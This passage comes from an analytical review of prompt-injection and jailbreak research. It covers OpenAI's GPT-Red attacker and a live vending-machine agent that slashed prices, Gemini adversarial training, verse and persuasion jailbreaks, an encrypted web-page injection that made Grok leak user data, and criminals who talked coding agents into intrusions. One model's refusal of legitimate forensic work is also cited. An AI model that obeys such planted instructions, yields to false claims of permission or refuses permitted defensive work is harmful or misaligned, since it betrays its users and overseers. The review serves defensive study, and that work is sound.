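GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attack in a simulation, then sent it to the live agent with false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. This shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a deployed system, although the vending machine was a much easier target than a bank would be.

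### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company's tests cover planted injections and what it calls direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override system or developer instructions. The table lists the second kind as "user overrides" and gives the source of each set of attacks.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attack success against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
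| User overrides that imitate the model's own reasoning | A trained OpenAI attacker | 4.1% (94.8% against GPT-5.1) |
| Other user overrides | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Planted injections in held-out sets | OpenAI's automated attackers | 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |
| New injections in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, with access to the model | Under 4% of attempts |
| Injections from the competition itself | People, writing before GPT-5.6 existed | 0% |

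Most of the attacks came from OpenAI's own attackers, including five of the six test sets for user overrides. The sixth came from an online game in which people tried to get past each other's password protection. The 0.05% figure is for attacks by the same model that supplied training attacks, so it is weak evidence of transfer.

The held-out sets are a stricter test. For one, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks that worked less often on a defending model, then tested it on the other half. It also held out one dataset from each type of task and every example of agents working on code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every case and 89% in the best. Protection was much weaker here than on familiar material, even allowing for the unusually hard attacks and for some grading errors that may have lowered the scores.

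The result on human attacks is the most encouraging, because GPT-Red didn't write them. After a person corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted them all. But the competitors had aimed their injections at older models and couldn't revise them against GPT-5.6.

None of these results gives a proper transfer ratio. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which also differ in general abilities and other training. It hasn't published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red, and earlier models in the series had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The comparison of GPT-5 Mini trained with and without IH-Challenge is better evidence that this sort of training causes the improvement.

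TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that planted injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly less often against Terra and Luna. These rates are averages over attempts. If every attempt against Sol had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 85% of the time. Some clustering of successes would lower that figure, but a persistent attacker could still succeed.

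Protection also depends on what the attacker practised. GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for versions released in August, reports that the models did about as well as recent predecessors against jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation, as one would expect if training against injections did little for jailbreaks. The updated Sol resisted every known injection in a test of connected services such as email, but an earlier model had also scored 100%. OpenAI tested these versions at their lowest reasoning settings and regards the jailbreak results as provisional.

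### Google's earlier attempt

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on automated attacks in 2025 and then attacked it again. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives separate results for a tool that appeared in the training and one that did not. OpenAI's published averages don't allow that comparison.

The researchers used three methods to find injections that made Gemini leak private information. The first was TAP, the tree search that StruQ's developers had also used. The second was an actor-critic method, in which one model writes an injection and another suggests improvements. The third was beam search, which adds random tokens and keeps those that make a leak more likely. A language model then used the successful injections to generate many thousands of new ones. The researchers paired these with answers that completed the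 user's task without following the injection, and fine-tuned Gemini on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning.

On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Training had not included the tools in this set, so the protection seemed to transfer well. Shi and colleagues then reran all three methods against Gemini 2.5. They looked for a single injection that would work in many conversations, and measured the share of held-out conversations in which the best one obtained a passport number. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

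| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Transfer ratio, email to calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8%, 53.6% | 100%, 94.6% | 0.12 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2%, 40.8% | 96.8%, 59.6% | 1.00 |
| Beam search | 74.8%, 4.2% | 98.6%, 0% | 1.06 |

The protection carried over fully to the new tool against two of the methods and hardly at all against TAP. Barnett and Ceci's work would lead one to expect this, because the ratio for "a new tool" depends on the attack method. An average over the three methods would hide the weakness to TAP, which is the method an attacker should choose. The static test was misleading too. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini's robustness.

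Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and the researchers think this worked against the training. A model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The ratios in the table therefore reflect both the adversarial training and other changes between the models.

OpenAI's later results look much better than Google's, but the two companies measured different things. Google's 94.6% is the success rate of the best injection its attacker could find, while OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over GPT-Red's attempts, including the poor ones. OpenAI's approach has an advantage in principle, because GPT-Red had to keep finding attacks on defenders that were learning to resist it, whereas Google collected attacks that worked on existing models and trained on those. Neither company reported an experiment that separates the effect of this difference from that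 of OpenAI's much larger scale of training.

Shi and colleagues conclude that training should be one of several defenses. Adding a warning after the untrusted text not to disclose private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning but no adversarial training, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0. The warning accounted for most of the reduction in that test, but it would also hinder users who want the agent to share private information with someone.

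### Newer models

OpenAI used the method again with its next model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's planted injections rose from 96.23% of attempts to 99.79%. On the same simple assumption as before, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, down from 85%. Resistance to user overrides reached 99.99%.

The card also has better evidence on transfer, though for jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in its static jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A separate test used attackers that could adapt over a conversation and that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This suggests that a model's defences can also improve against attackers it did not train with. However, OpenAI built all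 of these attackers, and Astra's training included other new techniques.

Gray Swan, an outside tester, worked with OpenAI on prompt injection tests of Astra, and with Britain's AI Security Institute on tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that single attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time across 19 scenarios, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate stayed close to zero when the attacker had 100 attempts. So very low success rates don't appear only in developers' own tests, at least in a fixed group of scenarios.

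### Can the developer's attacker anticipate outsiders?

An attack that imitates a model's own reasoning is the best evidence that OpenAI's automated attacker can find attacks that outsiders would also find. GPT-Red's training produced this attack, and another research group discovered it independently at about the same time. OpenAI could train against it, but the timing suggests that the company's head start may be short.

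OpenAI has some lasting advantages over outsiders. Its attacker can see the defending model's private reasoning, make many attempts without being blocked, and practise on a model before its release. Stronger language models also make stronger attackers, so the attacker can improve along with the models it tests. Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each generation of models helps protect the next.

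But GPT-Red can invent attacks only within the rules OpenAI sets. It may alter one tool response or a small set of files, and it pursues goals the researchers choose. An outside attacker could plant pieces of text in several places, each of which looks harmless until an agent reads them all. In the jailbreak tasks, OpenAI also rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible conversations, which would exclude the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces. With these limits, OpenAI keeps the training realistic but also defines in advance what counts as an attack.

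GPT-Red may share blind spots with the models it protects, because it began as GPT-5.5. If neither the attacker nor the defenders have learned to use a trick, self-play won't reward a defence against it. Using many defenders only partly reduces this risk, because OpenAI made them too. People and other companies' attacker models are more likely to try something that OpenAI's models have all missed.

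The closest test of this is still a contest in which 127 paid attackers, who were new to the model and could revise their attacks, tried to break GPT-5 Mini. The researchers ran the same contest without the training for comparison. Training against an automated attacker cut the participants' success by about two thirds. That experiment used a simpler automated attacker than GPT-Red and much easier tasks than a browser agent faces. OpenAI has not reported a comparable contest in which people adapt their attacks to versions of GPT-5.6 trained with and without GPT-Red.

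## New attacks on deployed models in 2025 and 2026

Unlike paid contestants, who attack a model under its developer's rules, outside researchers and criminals choose how they attack commercial models. Three attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 differ from ordinary red-team prompts in different ways: one changes the wording of a request, another changes who is asking or why, and the third changes where an instruction seems to come from. Developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only estimate how much an attack differs from it.

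### Harmful requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models from nine developers. They wrote 20 of the poems by hand, each a short metaphorical scene that ended with an instruction. They then had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 requests from a public safety benchmark into verse, using five of the hand-written poems as style guides. Every model received each prompt once, with no follow-up.

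On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of the 1,200 requests when they were written in prose and 43.1% when they were written in verse. The table gives the results by developer.

| Developer | Attack success, prose | Attack success, verse | Rough transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 0.93 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 0.74 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 0.58 |
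| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 0.51 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 0.40 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 0.38 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 0.31 |

The ratios assume that a model without safety training would answer every request, whether in prose or verse. Under that assumption, training cut the attack success rate on DeepSeek by 90% in prose and 28% in verse, which gives a ratio of 0.28/0.90, or 0.31. An untrained model would probably misunderstand some of the poems, so the true ratios are likely lower.

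A low success rate in prose did not predict a low rate in verse. Qwen3 Max gave unsafe answers to 2.9% of requests in prose and 55.4% in verse, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 2.3% in prose and 0.6% in verse.

The hand-written poems succeeded more often, 62% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to nine, Claude Opus 4.1 to seven and GPT-5 to two. So the Claude models seem much less well protected against a skilled writer than the table suggests. However, the hand-written poems covered different subjects, including weapons and hacking, and the researchers call them their "top 20". If the researchers kept these poems because they had worked, the 62% overstates how often such poems succeed.

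Verse greatly changes the wording of a request but keeps its content, purpose and setting the same. Refusal examples probably contained little poetry, just as they seem to have contained few past-tense questions. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) likewise attributes the weakness to safety training that does not generalise beyond instructional prose. The pattern across subjects also resembles the past-tense results. Verse raised the success rate by 44.7 percentage points for requests that invade someone's privacy but by only 24.6 points for sexual content, where a telltale word may be enough to trigger a refusal.

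But metaphor tends to remove such words, and the experiment can't separate the effects of metaphor, metre, storytelling and unusual vocabulary. Testing prose with the same metaphors would have helped. If it worked as well as verse, the attack would be a form of euphemism, which red-teamers have tried for years.

Some of the models that resisted the poems may not have recognised the danger. Bisconti and colleagues note that the smallest model in the GPT-5 family resisted best, perhaps because it couldn't work out the requests in the poems. GPT-3.5 Turbo had seemed to resist Base64 for the same reason. But size doesn't explain the results in general, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed on 23.3% of the poems and the larger gpt-oss-120b on 8.9%. The study included no harmless poems, and it counted an answer as safe if it only discussed the poem as a metaphor. So Claude Haiku 4.5 might have understood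 the requests and refused them, missed their meaning, or refused strange verse of any kind.

The scoring is also open to some doubt. The three language models that judged the answers were among the 25 being tested, and they counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even if the answer contained little useful detail. Five people checked 600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the judges, so the gap between prose and verse is probably real, but the rates don't measure how often an attacker would have got usable instructions.

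### Ordinary persuasion

Ordinary persuasion takes less effort than writing verse. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion that salespeople use every day. The principles come from a book on influence by Robert Cialdini, who is a member of the group, based largely at the Wharton business school. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

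Persuasion raised the average rate of compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the persuasive version added or changed | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A relative asked instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people were said to do the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous scientist asked instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
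| Scarcity | Time was running out | 54% | 63% |
| Reciprocity | The user had taken more trouble over a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Liking | The user praised the model | 19% | 26% |

The success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The controls make this much better evidence of cause than most jailbreak studies provide. The success rates are less informative, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes, but not always, helped with. The 35.3% figure therefore isn't the rate at which these models answer dangerous questions in general.

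The controls also varied more than the persuasion did. With the same models and substances, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on how the control prompt framed the question. In the example given for commitment, the control simply asks the question, and it got answers 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, unity, reciprocity and liking all did worse than that. An attacker who invented a relative or a famous scientist would have gained nothing over a plain request, because the fictional scene lowered compliance by more than the persuasion raised it. Commitment did far better than asking directly, and it is a short version of the gradual conversations that red-teamers already use.

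None of these techniques is new to people, and role play and false credentials have long been part of jailbreaking. The wording of the persuasive prompts is about as close to that of ordinary red-team prompts as an attack can be. The unity and authority prompts differ from their controls almost only in who is speaking, and for unity that difference was enough to double the rate. A measure based on shared features would class this as near transfer. Barnett and Ceci's dimensions of distance account for the result better because they separate differences in social setting from differences in content.

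Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text to defer to experts and be more lenient with relatives, and that later training on human ratings rewards them for being agreeable, but they did not test this. If they are right, the failure comes from competing objectives, and adding a few hundred refusals to the training data might not fix it, although that did work for the past-tense attack.

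Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had resisted attacks written in verse well. GPT-5 mini failed on 3.7% of the machine-written poems. The requests in the poetry study were different and much more clear-cut, so the two studies don't show that persuasion is a stronger attack than verse. But they suggest that a model can be robust to strange wording and still be influenced by the social details of a borderline request.

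Newer models may be more resistant to persuasion. In the group's earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by about 39 percentage points, compared with 16 for the reasoning models. Some of the difference could be because the earlier study included an easier request, for the model to insult the user. The reasoning models' chains of thought sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them, but the tactic evidently still worked in some of those cases.

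### Encrypted instructions

*Zero-click Grok data theft* (Adversa AI, August 2026) describes a prompt injection against xAI's Grok. Adversa AI sells security for AI agents. The attacker puts a block of encrypted text on a web page, along with the key and a request to decrypt it. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the text in its code sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) and follows the instructions in it. These tell Grok to collect the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation, and then to open a web address that contains them. This sends the data to the attacker's server, and the user sees no warning.

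A language model can decode Base64 or a simple cipher by itself, but undoing strong encryption requires running the algorithm, so a filter that only reads text cannot read the encrypted instructions. Adversa AI says the main novelty is that the instructions reach the model as the output of a program the model has just run. It acknowledges that researchers have shown since 2023 how to leak data through a code tool's web requests.

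According to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026), the attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts on Grok 4.5 Fast. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 65%. The failures came from decryption mistakes, not from Grok blocking the attack, so Grok apparently followed the instructions whenever it recovered them.

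Adversa AI also attacked Google's Gemini. This attack was a jailbreak, because the prompt came from the user rather than a web page. The decrypted text imitated an error message, with a false notice that the safety policy was off and some reasoning written as though Gemini had produced it. Gemini wrote the forbidden answer and encrypted it before replying, so a filter on its output could not read it. The attack combined several tricks that developers already knew about. OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red had succeeded by imitating a model's own reasoning, and Anthropic had redesigned its classifiers because of disguised answers.

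Adversa AI reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix and didn't answer further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Google received no report because its programme for security flaws excludes jailbreaks. The success rate against Gemini still fell sharply over the summer, but Adversa AI can't say whether a new filter, a new model version or both were responsible. If nobody at Google was working on this particular attack, the fall may be a rare example of general protection working against a new real-world attack, but there are no rates to support this.

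The attack's setting and apparent speaker are far from what an agent trained on plain-text injections has seen, though the decrypted instructions may be worded in an ordinary way. A model that had learned the principle behind OpenAI's instruction hierarchy would have ignored these instructions however they arrived. Grok obeyed them, so it had not learned that principle, and the problem is more than a gap in the attacks its training covered. It is unclear whether the attack needed encryption. Adversa AI concedes that a weaker encoding might have got past the same filters, and it doesn't report testing the same instructions in plain text, so Grok might simply be poor at resisting injections.

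Adversa AI recommends fixing the software around the model instead of retraining the model. For example, it suggests that the agent read untrusted pages in a separate context with no tools, and ask the user before contacting a new address. The company has a commercial interest in this advice because its product monitors agents' actions, but independent tests support it: ordinary program code stopped attacks when trained defences failed. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions a similar attack in the same week that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password.

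### What criminals and state groups did

Adversa's attack took some ingenuity, and there were no reports of anyone using it for crime. Real criminals seem to succeed with simpler methods. In August 2026, the security group Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. In most cases, the hacker simply claimed to have permission and the model went ahead.

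Hackers usually claimed to own the target, or described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty (in which companies pay people to report security flaws). Some split a job into harmless-looking parts and spread them across several sessions. One saved the claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory, so it applied to every later conversation. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided each intrusion among more than a dozen agents and described the tasks in neutral language. No agent was given the whole plan, and Talos found almost no sign of refusals.

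Models sometimes objected. One hacker, who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had built the basic tool. Another hacker wanted to send "account update" emails to tens of millions of people. The model said this was close to phishing, but withdrew its objection when he claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his website. In a third case, the model refused to look for flaws in a Telegram app, so the hacker switched to a model without safety training, which did the work.

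These methods are familiar, and their wording is very close to that of normal requests. They differ from legitimate requests in purpose, which the hacker can lie about. Talos also found an apparently genuine bug-bounty researcher who gave the model similar instructions and got similar help. Even a model that understands it should help only authorised testers may have no way to check who is authorised. More training on attack prompts wouldn't provide that information, so many of these cases are poor evidence about transfer. Hephaestus poses a related problem, because a model that sees only one fragment of an operation can't judge the whole.

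Training a model to distrust all such claims would make it less useful to defenders. Cisco Talos has also complained of a "safety penalty" for defenders. In July 2026, for example, a commercial model refused to analyse forensic data for the AI company Hugging Face while the company was dealing with a breach.

State groups have also used commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used Claude to help register domains, run phishing campaigns and rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. In another, criminals associated with the ShinyHunters collective used AI agents to break into companies and extort them. For about three weeks,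 one attacker used an AI access key stolen from a victim, which may have made the requests look like a legitimate customer's. CyberScoop (2026) notes that the report also covers a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits.

Anthropic describes what the attackers achieved in the Russian and ShinyHunters operations in much more detail than how they got past Claude's refusals. Many of the steps, such as registering a domain or sorting files, are ordinary work that a model has little reason to refuse, and, as with Hephaestus, the harm came from combining the steps.

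Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 was available for only the last part of the period, and criminals who could already get what they needed from other Claude models had little reason to switch.

### What the published record leaves out

Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, since someone who tried rewriting requests as legal contracts or recipes and got only refusals would have had little to report. Reports of criminal misuse have the same bias, because an attempt that ends with a refusal usually leaves no victim and leads to no investigation.

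A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a share $s$ of all attempts succeed, and that a success is $r$ times as likely as a failure to become public. The share of publicly known attempts that succeeded is then

$$\frac{rs}{rs+1-s}.$$

If a successful attack is 100 times as likely to enter the public record as a failed one ($r = 100$), and 1% of attempts succeed, successes make up about half of the record. If 10% succeed, they make up about 92%. A tenfold difference in the success rate would therefore appear as less than a twofold difference in the record, and nobody knows the actual value of $r$.

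The bias is weaker within a study that fixes its prompts in advance and reports every result. Meincke and colleagues give figures for all seven principles, including those with small effects, and Bisconti and colleagues report the models that resisted verse as well as those that failed. These studies can show how often a given attack works on a given model, but not how often new attacks work in general, because the researchers chose verse and persuasion over many other ideas.

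Reports of misuse have further gaps. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it has found. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. The Talos logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and probably over-represent those who got enough help to keep going. The security company Bitsight found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still on offer in criminal forums, but that doesn't show that they work on current models.

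Some of the missing cases would make the training look worse. People tend to keep profitable jailbreaks secret, and developers can't report misuse they never detected. The record therefore omits both blocked attempts and the most successful ones, and the record alone doesn't show which omission is larger.

Developers' public figures mostly don't show how many attempted attacks were blocked. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic called its safeguards "generally effective", which is a judgement rather than a rate. Its 2026 report describes operations that it disrupted, often after Claude had done much of the work. Mishcon de Reya cites Anthropic data on 832 accounts, 67.3% of which used AI to write malware. Those accounts were known cases of misuse, so the figure doesn't show how many other people asked for malware and were refused. Even a full count of refusals would need sorting, because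 some would be of harmless requests and others would be of repeat attempts by the same person. To estimate how often the training works, a developer would have to take a random sample of conversations, have people identify the harmful requests, and report how many the model refused.
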